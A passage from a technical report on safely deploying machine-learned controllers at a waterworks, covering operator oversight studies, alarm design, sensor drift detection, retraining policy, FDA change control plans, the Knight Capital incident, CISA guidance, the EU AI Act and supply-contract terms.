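More automation can also help operators during disruptions. In an experiment in a complex control environment, described in Balfe's *Impact of Automation*, participants reported less workload as automation increased, both during disruptions and in normal running. Performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation.

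**Trials with AI advice.** Much less is known about how control-room staff use machine-learned recommendations. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) studies GridOptions, a tool that the grid company TenneT has installed in a working control room. GridOptions suggests several ways to prevent overloaded power lines over the next 24 hours and shows evidence for and against each one. Staff make every decision.

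All eight senior staff who use GridOptions took part and worked through 11 small tasks. Nobody failed a task, although four people needed some help. The average score was 90 out of 100. Trust in AI tools was lower, at 69. Three of the eight also rated workload and usability, and gave the tool a workload score of zero. That score probably understates the workload, because the researchers had picked two of the three for their excellent results in the first round.

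These are good usability results. But the researchers, two of whom work at TenneT, never gave the staff poor advice, so the study can't show whether the staff would notice it.

Studies on simulated plants allow more experimental control. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) put 92 people, mostly chemical-engineering students, in charge of a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group of 23 had the basic system, and a second had an alarm system that filtered out unimportant alarms. A third also had procedures on screen, and a fourth had all of these features plus AI advice. Comparing the groups helps separate the value of the AI from that of better alarms, which an operator could buy without machine learning. In the hardest scenario, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes until a field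 worker could repair the fault.

Amazu and colleagues found measures in the simulator's ordinary logs that helped predict whether a person would respond correctly. This is useful because most plants already store such data. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) also compares groups with and without AI recommendations, and its initial findings favour the recommendations in difficult situations.

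*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022), from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, describes a study with only one participant, but its method is worth copying. The participant worked on seven simulated grid problems twice, on different days, once with advice from a neural network and once without. The researchers recorded the time taken, the size of the changes made and any limits still broken, and asked about trust and workload after each trial. They also measured the variation in time between heartbeats, which falls as mental effort rises. The heart data consistently suggested that the advice made the work harder in three scenarios and easier in one. With a single participant, this may be chance, but checking a recommendation does take effort.

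The European project AI4REALNET, which funded the GridOptions study, is preparing larger evaluations for power grids, railways and air traffic. The project's report for the year to September 2025, CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, lists 62 indicators and 12 test scenarios. It includes protocols for measuring workload and trust, but no results from trials with staff.

The missing test could be modelled on one from medicine. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a simulated ward where clinicians were shown some deliberately unsafe AI recommendations, such as sharply raising the dose of a drug that increases blood pressure when the patient's pressure was already high. The study measured whether the clinicians rejected the advice or called for senior help.

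The waterworks could do the same with recorded evenings and a simulated tank. If staff caught all 29 planted errors, the operator could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 1 in 10 under those conditions. Errors would be harder to catch on real shifts, because staff who know they are being tested expect mistakes, and a test that planted errors at a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take too long.

### How much oversight is worth

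The argument that oversight adds little is that simple equipment protects more reliably and at lower cost. A monitor in the PLC can wait until the water level reaches 1.3 m before starting the pumps, whereas a person needs time to understand the situation and has to begin at 1.75 m or higher. On the evening with steady consumption of 600 m³/h, holding the extra 0.45 to 0.9 m of water until electricity gets cheaper costs the operator about €7 to €13.50.

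Bainbridge raises the more basic problem that staff can't properly check a controller's decisions as they happen if the operator installed it because it makes better decisions than people do. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She also cites a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because the person made every decision anyway and then had to check the computer as well.

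There is also a strong case on the other side, because the model lacks some of the information that operators have. It has no access to the maintenance plan on the whiteboard, or to the phone calls in which a customer reports water coming up through the road or a factory asks for extra supply tomorrow. In 2003, FirstEnergy received the right information by telephone while its own screens looked normal.

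Someone also has to decide which needs the plant should meet when it can't meet them all. Engineers can program a pump to start at 1.3 m, but people will want a person to decide whether to cut off a factory so that the hospital keeps its water. In some places the law also requires human oversight.

Each argument is right about a different kind of task. Staff are poor at checking individual decisions made every 5 minutes, so the PLC's limits and monitor should check those. Staff are much better at noticing that the situation has changed, and at deciding how much water to hold for the next shift or whether the learned controller should run. An operator that gives staff these decisions should either leave staff out of the calculation for fast faults or claim no more than the 1 in 10 that a tested alarm response can support.

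### Designing the work around the people

If a company with 50 tanks leaves its alarms set at 2.0 m, staff could get an alarm about every 5 minutes between 18:00 and 22:00 on an ordinary evening. Lowering every alarm to 1.4 m would leave staff only 3 minutes to think.

It is better to base the alarm on the time left. If r is the rate at which the level is falling, in metres per minute, and staff get 15 minutes to think, then

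alarm level = 1.0 + r · (10 + 15)

With both pumps off at peak consumption, the alarm sounds at 1.75 m. If a burst main raises the outflow to 1,500 m³/h, it sounds at 2.25 m. On the evening with steady consumption of 600 m³/h, it would sound at 1.5 m, so it stays silent as long as the controller keeps the level above 1.6 m.

The alarm system needs its own alarm, as Bainbridge suggested long before the blackout. Like the learned controller, the alarm computer can send a heartbeat to a separate device, which sounds a horn if the heartbeat stops. A hard-wired level gauge on the control-room wall would let staff check the level shown on the screen at a glance. These devices matter more as operators add AI to the alarm system too. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents a tool that uses an AI model to help grid staff handle alarms. A tool like this could hide an alarm by mistake, so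 the most serious alarms should also reach staff directly.

**Unfamiliar conditions.** The display should show when the controller's inputs are unlike its training data. For the tank, a simple check is whether consumption is between 300 and 900 m³/h. The display should also flag unusual combinations, such as low consumption with a fast-falling level. The warning has to be rare to be useful. If it appears with 5% of decisions, staff will see 14 a day. AI4REALNET's grid assistant includes an alarm function, according to a status presentation (AI4REALNET, 2026), and researchers have proposed that such assistants should warn staff in advance when confidence in an action is low.

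No check of this kind can find a problem that isn't in the inputs, such as an unreported pump outage.

A controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a pipe starts to leak 100 m³/h. The controller runs the pumps a little more, so the water level looks normal while 2,400 m³ a day leaks into the ground. Staff should therefore see both the level and how much the pumps are running compared with a similar day.

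An explanation such as "pumps off because electricity is cheaper from 22:00" can accurately describe the controller's reasoning both on a safe evening and on one when a pump is out, so it doesn't help staff tell the two apart. It may even make a bad recommendation easier to accept, because it sounds sensible. Staff can do more with the assumptions behind the advice, such as two available pumps, consumption of 600 m³/h and a lowest level of 1.6 m at 20:25. They can compare the number of pumps with the whiteboard and the consumption with a flow meter. GridOptions goes further by offering alternatives, which makes it harder to click "accept" by reflex.

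**Practice without the model.** Bainbridge suggests letting staff control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or on a simulator if that is impractical. At the waterworks, staff could run the pumps by hand for one filling cycle a month, with the PLC ready to take over. Running the old rule for one day a week, suggested earlier as a test of the fallback, would also remind everyone how the rule normally behaves.

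Trainers can also measure whether people are following events. In simulator training that PNNL ran with four utilities, the trainer paused from time to time to ask staff about the state of the system. For the tank, good questions would be which pumps are running, which could run, and how long the water will last if none do. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automation may require the most staff training, because staff so rarely intervene. An operator should include the cost of this training when it calculates the savings from automation.

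Shift staff should help fill in the hazard table and set the controller's limits from the start, because they know which valve sticks, which sensor is distrusted and which customers phone first when the pressure drops. They should also see the controller's recommendations in shadow mode before it controls anything. In the GridOptions study, the only favourable usability statement that staff rated lower than the others was that the tool was well integrated. This sort of problem is easier to fix early. For the example tank, staff might well first request an on-screen button to mark a pump as out of service, so that the controller has this information as soon as they do.

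## Drift, retraining and planning cycles

Drift is a growing mismatch between the plant and the data the model learned from. It happens when, for example, a pump wears out over five years, a new housing estate fills up or a level sensor slowly loses its calibration. Staff can press an on-screen button to record that a pump is out of service, but nobody records these gradual changes that way. Drift can make the model's decisions worse each month, even if the software hasn't changed since it passed every test.

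### Where drift comes from

Ageing equipment is the most predictable source of drift. If wear reduces each of the example tank's pumps from 600 to 540 m³/h, their combined spare capacity at peak consumption falls from 300 to 180 m³/h. Refilling the tank from 2.5 to 4.5 m then takes over five and a half hours instead of 3 hours 20 minutes. Luo and colleagues describe a similar decline at the chiller plants, where scale, biofilm, dirt and corrosion on the heat exchangers reduce a chiller's capacity over months to years.

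Sensors drift as well. Suppose the tank's level sensor reads too high by an additional 1 cm each week. After 20 weeks, a learned controller that holds the displayed level at 1.6 m is holding the true level at 1.4 m, 5 cm above the critical limit.

Repairs can cause sudden jumps in equipment performance or sensor readings. Cleaning a heat exchanger improves a chiller's efficiency at once, and recalibrating a sensor shifts all its readings overnight. A jump can be dangerous even when the plant is in better condition. Suppose engineers fitted the model to data from the worn pumps, and a technician then restores them to 600 m³/h. In the quietest hours, the model predicts that running both pumps for half an hour will raise the level from 4.95 to 5.73 m. The repaired pumps would raise it to 5.85 m, which is above the tank's overflow level of 5.8 m.

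A new factory that uses 150 m³/h could also raise peak consumption to 1,050 m³/h, which is outside the training data. The critical limit would then be out of date, because 45 minutes of peak consumption would need 1.58 m of water instead of 1.35 m. Retraining the model won't correct that limit, since engineers calculated it separately, using the old peak.

Retraining can adapt the model to changes such as worn pumps or a new factory. If a sensor's readings are drifting, retraining makes matters worse because the model learns the sensor's error. Its predictions then match the displayed level more closely while the true level keeps falling.

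### Detecting drift

A range check rejects readings the plant can't produce, such as a tank level of 9 m or a fall of 50 cm in 5 minutes. It catches broken wires and wrong units but misses a sensor that drifts slowly, because a reading of 3.2 m looks normal even when the true level is 3.0 m.

A physical balance check compares measurements that have to agree. For the tank, over one hour,

expected change in level = (inflow − outflow) / 500

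If two pumps should deliver 1,200 m³/h but deliver only 1,080, the level ends the hour 24 cm lower than expected. The check therefore finds worn pumps, as well as leaks and stuck sensors. It hardly helps with a creeping level sensor, because an error that is the same at the start and end of the hour cancels out. Running the check over a week doesn't solve this, because at an average flow of 600 m³/h, a 1% flow meter error adds up to about 1,000 m³, or 2 m of water, which hides 1 cm of creep.

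To find the creep, staff need another measurement of the level, such as the pressure gauge at the bottom of the tank. Suppose they compare the two once a week. A fixed alarm at 20 cm takes 20 weeks to detect the fault. A cumulative sum adds up the smaller errors and detects it sooner:

S(n) = max(0, S(n−1) + e(n) − 2)

Here e(n) is the error in week n, in centimetres, and the 2 is an allowance for harmless differences between the instruments. The alarm sounds when S reaches 30. Ignoring noise, the sum develops like this:

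| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, cm | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 21 | 28 | 36 |

The alarm sounds in week 10. A fixed alarm at 10 cm would sound in the same week, but a single misreading of 15 cm would also set it off. The same misreading adds only 13 to the sum, which then shrinks by 2 a week if the next comparisons show no error. The sum also catches a sensor that stays 5 cm too high, which neither fixed alarm would ever detect. In that case the sum grows by 3 a week and reaches 30 in week 10. Staff need a separate sum for a sensor that reads too low. Lowering the sum's threshold to 15 would catch the creep in week 7, but then a single misreading of 17 cm would cause a false alarm.

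Cumulative sums are a method of statistical process control, which CISA suggests for spotting outliers in a model's output. The waterworks could apply the same formula to the daily error of its consumption forecast. CISA also advises operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control. At the tank, staff could raise the learned controller's lower limit by 10 cm when the alarm sounds, and go back to the old rule if the sensor's error reaches 20 cm before someone recalibrates it. The old rule uses the same sensor, but it would start the pumps at a true level of 2.3 m, with 77 minutes of peak consumption left.

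Data errors can last a long time if nobody looks for them systematically. ERCOT traced most anomalies in its real-time electricity prices to wrong input data, and reports that its existing rule-based checks could miss some problems for over six months.

### Management of change

Operators usually respond to drift by retraining the model, which changes the software that runs the plant. Plants control such changes through management of change, a formal review before anyone alters equipment, software or procedures. For the tank, the review would record the reason for the change, the hazard table entries it affects, the tests to repeat, who approves it and how to undo it. Boeing's increase in MCAS's range from 0.6° to 2.5° is the sort of change that needs this kind of review.

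Reviews take time, so plants usually exempt like-for-like replacements, where the new part meets the same specification as the old one. For example, an electrician can swap a burnt-out pump motor for the same model without a review, but a more powerful motor needs one because it could raise the pressure in the mains.

The exemption makes sense for a motor because its specification covers nearly everything that matters to the plant. Learned controllers have no such specification. A retrained model can have the same inputs, outputs and file name as the old one but take different actions in thousands of situations.

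The exemption can also hide changes that matter to the model. A maintenance crew treats replacing a worn pump with a new one of the same type as like for like, but for a model fitted to the worn pump, the plant has changed, and in the earlier example this leads to an overflow. The operator should therefore list the repairs that require a check of the model, along with changes to the software between the model and the equipment. During the chiller-plant trials, engineers changed the program that turned the learned controller's actions into equipment commands several times.

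### "The retrained model scores better, so it is a routine update"

A retrained model is usually scored by its average error on recent data, which can improve while rare cases get worse. Suppose retraining reduces the error of the consumption forecast from 30 to 24 m³/h on 350 ordinary evenings a year, but raises it from 40 to 90 m³/h on the 15 hottest. The yearly average falls from about 30 to 27 m³/h, so the new model scores better. But if it underestimates consumption by 90 m³/h throughout a five-hour peak, the tank ends the evening 0.9 m lower than planned, compared with 0.4 m under the old model.

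The score may also measure the wrong thing. Some of the chiller-plant models predicted energy use well while ignoring the settings they were supposed to help choose.

The argument for routine retraining is much stronger for a forecast than for a controller. Staff can check a forecast against actual consumption, and limits in the PLC restrict the damage a bad one can do. Retraining a forecast can reasonably become routine once engineers have agreed which tests each new version has to pass, including one on the hottest evenings. But if the supplier retrains the network that chooses the pump actions, the proof that it runs both pumps at 1.8 m no longer applies, and engineers have to run the verifier again.

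### How often to retrain

An operator can freeze the model, retrain it on a schedule or retrain it every day. Each policy needs different evidence.

| Policy | Main weakness | What the operator has to re-prove |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | The plant moves away from the training data | The plant still matches the conditions of the original tests |
| Retraining every three months | Any new version can introduce a fault | Each version passes the original tests, including a period in shadow mode |
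| Daily retraining | One day of bad data can change the controller overnight | The automatic tests reject bad versions, and the PLC's limits hold whatever the model does |

Retraining less often may not reduce the time a dangerous model spends in service. Suppose 1 in 100 retrained models is dangerous and automatic tests catch 95% of those, so 1 in 2,000 is dangerous and enters service. With daily retraining, this happens about once every five and a half years. With retraining every three months, it happens once every 500 years, but the dangerous model runs for three months instead of a day. Under both policies, a dangerous model is in service for an average of 4.4 hours a year.

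The slower schedule is safer because it leaves time for better tests. If two weeks in shadow mode and a review by engineers raise the share of dangerous models caught to 99.5%, the exposure falls to 26 minutes a year. Fewer releases also reduce the harm from faults that do their damage in the first hour, such as a mix-up of units. Daily versions aren't independent, since a drifting sensor would corrupt all of them.

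Daily retraining also makes an operating record harder to use. By the 3/T rule, a version that has run for one day without a failure could still fail as often as three times a day. A year without failures is little evidence about today's version, although it is some evidence that the retraining process and the fixed limits work.

Luo and colleagues retrained their chiller models every day on all the data collected so far, and the energy savings grew during the trial. They suggest that more data, software fixes and autumn weather may each explain the improvement, but they couldn't separate the three. The trial therefore shows that daily retraining is workable inside fixed limits, but not that a monthly schedule would have saved less.

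Freezing the model also has a drawback, because the system it was trained on can change. ERCOT expects its models to need substantial, continual tuning because the grid changes so quickly. For the tank, a sensible compromise is to retrain the forecasting model every three months, or sooner if the cumulative sum triggers an alarm, and to keep the network that chooses the actions frozen for longer.

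### Approving changes in advance

Makers of medical devices have the same problem. They normally need new authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety. Under a law from December 2022, the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

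The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together.

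The FDA's August 2025 edition keeps this structure.

Much of the protocol would suit a waterworks. It lists the triggers for retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a drift in the data. The manufacturer keeps the test data separate from the training data and compares each new version with both the original device and the latest version. Comparing only with the latest version would let small losses add up. If the share of emergencies detected may fall by 1 percentage point with each update, ten updates could reduce it from 95% to 85% without failing a test. When a version misses a criterion set in advance, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release it. The FDA also asks about plans for going back to an earlier version.

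The guidance includes hypothetical cases that show where a plan stops applying. In one, the FDA has approved a manufacturer's plan to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings, so that it works better for patients with a particular disorder. The manufacturer then has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan, so it needs new authorisation. In another, a retrained patient monitor turns out to predict a patient's decline before it begins. The manufacturer can't claim this without a new application, because its plan didn't cover how to test it.

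Manufacturers already use such plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software for diagnosing a lung disease. The retrained version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity on test data from patients who were not in the training set. It also had to perform no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. However, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, only 28 of the 168 devices the FDA authorised in 2024 had such a plan.

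A plan for the tank could permit retraining the forecast on new consumption data, but exclude new inputs, a different objective or a minimum level below 1.6 m. However, a waterworks lacks two conditions that help in medicine. The right diagnosis doesn't depend on the software, whereas a pump controller influences the tank levels that engineers later use to test it. A medical device manufacturer that departs from its plan can generally no longer sell the device legally, while a waterworks that skips a test may not have to answer to anyone outside the company.

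### Fitting the project to the operator's calendar

Operators plan over very different periods. ERCOT updates its machine-learned forecasts every hour, looking two hours, a day and a week ahead, but it calculates its need for reserve services only once a year. A learned controller has to fit both kinds of plan, as well as several slower ones.

| Planning cycle | A real interval | What has to be ready by then |
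|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead operating plan | ERCOT updates its day-ahead forecasts hourly | Staff have entered which pumps are available and decided how much water to hold. They can return to the old rule the same day. |
| Seasonal or yearly operating plan | ERCOT calculates reserve needs once a year | Engineers have tested the current version on last summer's hottest evenings and recalculated the limits for the new peak. |
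| Maintenance outage | Most US nuclear plants refuel every 18 to 24 months | New sensors and PLC programs are ready to install. Staff have rehearsed putting the old ones back before the restart. |
| Staff training | The SANS Institute recommends testing manual operation at least yearly | The screens, alarm levels and software version are final, so staff practise on what they will use. |
| Price or investment review | Five years for water companies in England and Wales | Managers have decided how much of the saving to count on, and kept enough money to go back to the old rule. |
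| Equipment replacement | 10 to 15 years or more for OT components, by NIST's estimate | Engineers have specified the sensors and data formats the model needs, and tested the old pump rule on the new PLC. |

The investment review can involve the decisions that are hardest to reverse. If the learned controller gets more use out of the existing tank, managers may cancel a planned second one. As with the grid company's solar connections, they should first check that one tank would be enough under the old rule alone. The savings are also modest. Even at €33 every evening, they would total about €60,000 per tank over five years, before the costs of retraining, testing and support.

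Machine learning could help to schedule planned outages. ERCOT lists forecasting forced outages (breakdowns that take equipment out of service) among its potential uses of machine learning. The model would learn from past breakdowns how their rate depends on outside conditions. In a fictional case from CISA, software predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, with the aim of cutting downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. Thirty days is enough notice for a plant that schedules outages days or weeks in advance.

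The main risk CISA gives for that case is replacing equipment too early. At the tank, a false warning could also put the water supply at risk, because inspecting a healthy pump leaves the town with only one. Staff should schedule these inspections for when consumption is low, and fill the tank first.

**Monthly releases and yearly outages.** Suppose a supplier releases a new model version every month, but a waterworks takes its control equipment out of service only once a year. Installing every release means twelve reviews a year, and no version runs for a whole summer. Installing one release a year gives each version a longer operating record. But each update then combines twelve months of changes, which makes faults harder to trace, and security fixes may wait most of a year.

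The operator can avoid most of this conflict by updating two parts of the system on different schedules. Software that can only choose setpoints within the PLC's limits can be updated every few months, after it passes the agreed tests. The operator changes the PLC's program, the limits, the alarms or the meaning of any signal only during the outage. An urgent security fix has to be installed sooner. For example, the operator could test it on the spare PLC, then install it at one tank before the rest. Separate schedules work only if the old and new parts remain compatible.

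### Knight Capital's update

On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because it had installed new software on only seven of its eight servers. The system followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

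Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Originally, a counter stopped Power Peg once it had filled an order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. In 2012, engineers wrote a new function to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched the old function on.

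A technician forgot to copy the new code to the eighth server, and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check. When orders with the flag arrived, seven servers ran the new function and the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped it. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades.

Knight's staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg started on those servers too.

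Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013).

A water company with 50 tanks could make the same mistake. Suppose the old PLC program has an unused flag that once kept the pumps off during tank cleaning. Engineers reuse it to mean "learned controller active", update 49 PLCs and miss one. At that tank, switching on the learned controller stops both pumps, and the level falls until the emergency switch acts. If staff respond by restoring the old program at the other 49 tanks while the flag is still on, the pumps stop at all 50.

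To prevent this, engineers should give every new function a new signal and remove code that nobody needs, but keep the old pump rule as the fallback. Each PLC can report its program version, and the learned controller can stay disabled wherever the version is wrong. When staff undo an update, they should switch off the learned controller and its flag before they change the PLCs.

Starting with a few sites helps only if the new function runs there. Knight installed its code in stages from 27 July, but the trading programme that used it didn't begin until 1 August.

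The previous October, Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks was still using test data from a weekend exercise when the market opened on Monday. Knight fixed that system but didn't check more broadly whether others could send wrong orders. A similar mistake is possible at the waterworks after shadow mode, in which the learned controller may receive the level of a simulated tank. If someone gives the controller command of the pumps and forgets to reconnect the real sensor, it will keep the simulated tank filled while the real one runs low.

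## Duties of operators, suppliers and regulators

Knight Capital wrote, ran and updated its own trading software, so there was little doubt that it should have prevented the mistake. A waterworks that buys a learned controller as a service may do none of these, because the supplier trains the model, often hosts it, and can replace it overnight.

### Safety, liability and control

Responsibility for safety is the duty to prevent harm. Legal liability determines who pays or faces punishment if harm occurs. Technical control is the practical ability to change what the software does.

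With the old pump rule, the waterworks has all three. If the example tank runs too low, an engineer opens the PLC's program and raises the start level. With a bought-in model, the waterworks still has to keep the town supplied, but how much it can do about the model depends on the arrangement:

| Arrangement | Who can change the model | What the waterworks can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier trains it, waterworks hosts a frozen copy | The supplier, by delivering a new version | Refuse the new version and keep the tested one |
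| Supplier trains and hosts it | The supplier, at any time | Tighten the PLC's limits or withdraw the controller |
| Supplier also maintains the PLC remotely | The supplier, at any time, along with the limits | Cut the link, and run the pumps by hand if the PLC's program is wrong |

A contract can shift liability to the supplier, but often not much of it. The controller saves €33 every evening, or about €12,000 a year. If the supplier charges a third of that and caps its liability at one year's fees, the cap is €4,000. At 600 m³/h and 150 litres per person a day, the tank serves about 96,000 people. The cap therefore comes to about 4 cents per person, and even unlimited compensation would be paid only after the tank had run dry.

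CISA says that people remain responsible for functional safety whatever tools they use. It advises operators to agree in advance which tasks belong to the AI manufacturer, the equipment supplier and any company that integrates or manages the system, partly to avoid confusion over liability after an incident.

### The December 2025 guidance

CISA, Australia's cyber security agency and seven partner agencies published their guidance on AI in OT on 3 December 2025. It has four principles:

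- Understand AI, including its risks, how to develop it securely and what staff need to learn.
- Consider whether AI suits the particular use in OT, and what data and supplier risks come with it.
- Establish governance, with clear roles, testing and checks on compliance.
- Build in oversight and failsafes, so that staff can monitor the system and the plant can cope when it fails.

Under the second principle, CISA wants operators to check whether an established technology would do the job before they consider AI. The US National Security Agency, a co-author, likewise advises in its summary that operators integrate AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks (NSA, 2025).

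CISA advises limiting active control without a human in the loop because problems can escalate before staff notice them, but it doesn't define what counts as being in the loop. The term might cover both staff who approve a range of setpoints once and staff who click "accept" 288 times a day, which earlier calculations showed to be a poor check. CISA warns more firmly against using language models for safety decisions, because they can invent plausible but false information. That warning, quoted earlier, covers "AI such as LLMs" (large language models), so it is unclear whether it also applies to a small network trained to run pumps.

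All of this advice is voluntary. The named industry contributors were BP, Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks, and unnamed Australian infrastructure organisations also contributed. All the named companies except BP sell networking or security products, which may be one reason the advice is more specific about data flows than about control.

CISA gives no method for choosing the thresholds at which operators should return to non-AI control. At the tank, engineers can calculate one from the spare water. With one pump out and a five-hour peak ahead, the learned controller fills the tank to 5.0 m, and the level is forecast to fall to 2.0 m by the end of the peak. The critical limit is 1.35 m, which leaves 0.65 m, or 325 m³, to spare. Over five hours, that is enough to cover a forecast that is 65 m³/h too low. The retrained model described earlier, which was off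 by 90 m³/h on the hottest evenings, would fail this test, while its predecessor, at 40 m³/h, would pass.

Returning to the old rule could make that evening worse, because the tank could run dry before the peak ends, whereas relying on the poor forecast still leaves 1.1 m in the tank. An operator therefore has to choose the fallback together with the threshold. In this case, the fallback should be the old rule plus an instruction to fill the tank by hand before the peak.

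### Standards still in preparation

CISA notes that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT. Two projects aim to fill the gap.

NIST is preparing a critical-infrastructure profile, which adapts its general AI risk framework to these sites. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) set out the plan on 7 April 2026. The profile is meant to help operators choose risk-management practices and turn them into requirements that suppliers can act on. It is also meant to cover old equipment, scattered sites, limited resources and the need to fail safely. The note is mostly a list of aims and a call for contributions, and NIST doesn't appear to have released a draft of the profile since. NIST is also revising the general framework, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

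The other project is ISO/IEC TS 22440, the follow-on to the technical report on AI and functional safety. The committees dropped the original single document on 6 May 2024 and registered a first part, on requirements, the same day. It covers the three uses of AI from the earlier report. Engineers are meant to use it with existing functional safety standards, so it won't replace IEC 61508. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. A supplier who promises compliance with TS 22440 today should have to name the part and the draft.

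### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its strictest rules may not apply to the tank's learned controller. Those rules cover "high-risk" systems, which, according to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, include AI intended as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

European Union lawmakers narrowed the term "safety component" in 2026. Under the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an AI system has a safety function if its provider (the company that develops it or puts it on the market) intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A system intended solely for optimisation, efficiency or automation does not have a safety function.

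*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, summarises further conditions in the Commission's draft guidelines. The system must protect the infrastructure directly, for example by detecting a dangerous situation, limiting harm or supervising another safety system. The deployer (the organisation using the system) must also be designated a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive, so the same software at an undesignated waterworks is outside this category.

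The high-risk classification can look odd. The Commission counts an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network as high-risk. A controller sold to cut the electricity bill probably isn't, although it can make the emergency switch act more often. If the supplier sold the controller's forecasts to prevent pressure losses instead, they might well be high-risk.

The legal category is a poor substitute for a hazard analysis because the narrow definition of high-risk depends on what the supplier says the product is for. But if the definition covered every program that interacted with a pump, suppliers would face heavy paperwork for harmless tools, and operators might put off adopting useful ones.

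The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) give examples that are hard to tell apart. They list software that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions such as load distribution or shutdown. They exclude similar software when a person checks the anomalies and the software only adds information to the decision. Many control rooms would fit both descriptions. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

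Providers of high-risk systems must do most of the work. They need a quality management system, technical documentation, a conformity assessment, registration and a plan for monitoring the product in use. Deployers must make sure that the people overseeing the system are competent (Mondaq, *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Since the amendment, providers and deployers of any AI system must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, a weaker duty than the original one, which was to ensure that understanding.

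| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety law |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities already used before December 2027 |

Other high-risk infrastructure systems in use before December 2027 are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether retraining a model every three months counts as such a change. A supplier who wants to stay exempt has a reason to call each new version a minor update, so operators should judge the version by its test results and ignore the label.

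The new dates are fixed and don't depend on technical standards being ready, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains that the Commission can set AI requirements for machinery under the Machinery Regulation instead of the AI Act.

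### What to put in the contract

Since the law may not cover the tank's controller, the waterworks has to get much of its protection from the supply contract. McCann FitzGerald notes that a designated operator can use its procurement documents to demand compliance with the law's high-risk requirements without revealing its designation, and there is no obvious reason other operators couldn't ask for the same.

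| Term | Why the waterworks needs it |
|---|---|
| Notice of faults | If the model mishandles a burst main at another customer's site, staff can withdraw it before one of their own mains bursts. |
| Notice of model changes | Thirty days leaves time for two weeks in shadow mode and a review by engineers. |
| Right to switch AI features off | At peak consumption with the pumps off, the tank loses 90 cm during a half-hour call to the supplier's help desk. |
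| Operation without the supplier's cloud | The pumps have to keep running through an outage, a billing dispute or the supplier's bankruptcy. |
| Access to logs | The site's own records show that the pumps were off. The supplier's records show which readings, forecast and model version led to that. |
| Support for the equipment's life | The PLC may last 15 years, and someone has to supply security fixes and compatible software throughout. |

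CISA recommends most of these terms, including that suppliers notify operators when they find signs that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The terms requiring notice of every model change and support for the equipment's whole life go beyond CISA's list and are based on the problems with retraining and old equipment described earlier. CISA also suggests agreeing on whether the supplier may train on the operator's data, and logging the AI's commands under a separate identity so that investigators can distinguish them from a person's.

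Suppliers have a weak case if they object to the cost of logging a process this slow, because 288 decisions a day make about 105,000 log entries a year, which fit easily on any office computer. They can fairly object that notice periods delay urgent fixes, so the contract can let them offer a security fix at once, provided that the operator decides when to install it and can go back to the previous version.

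### An update that adds a learned feature

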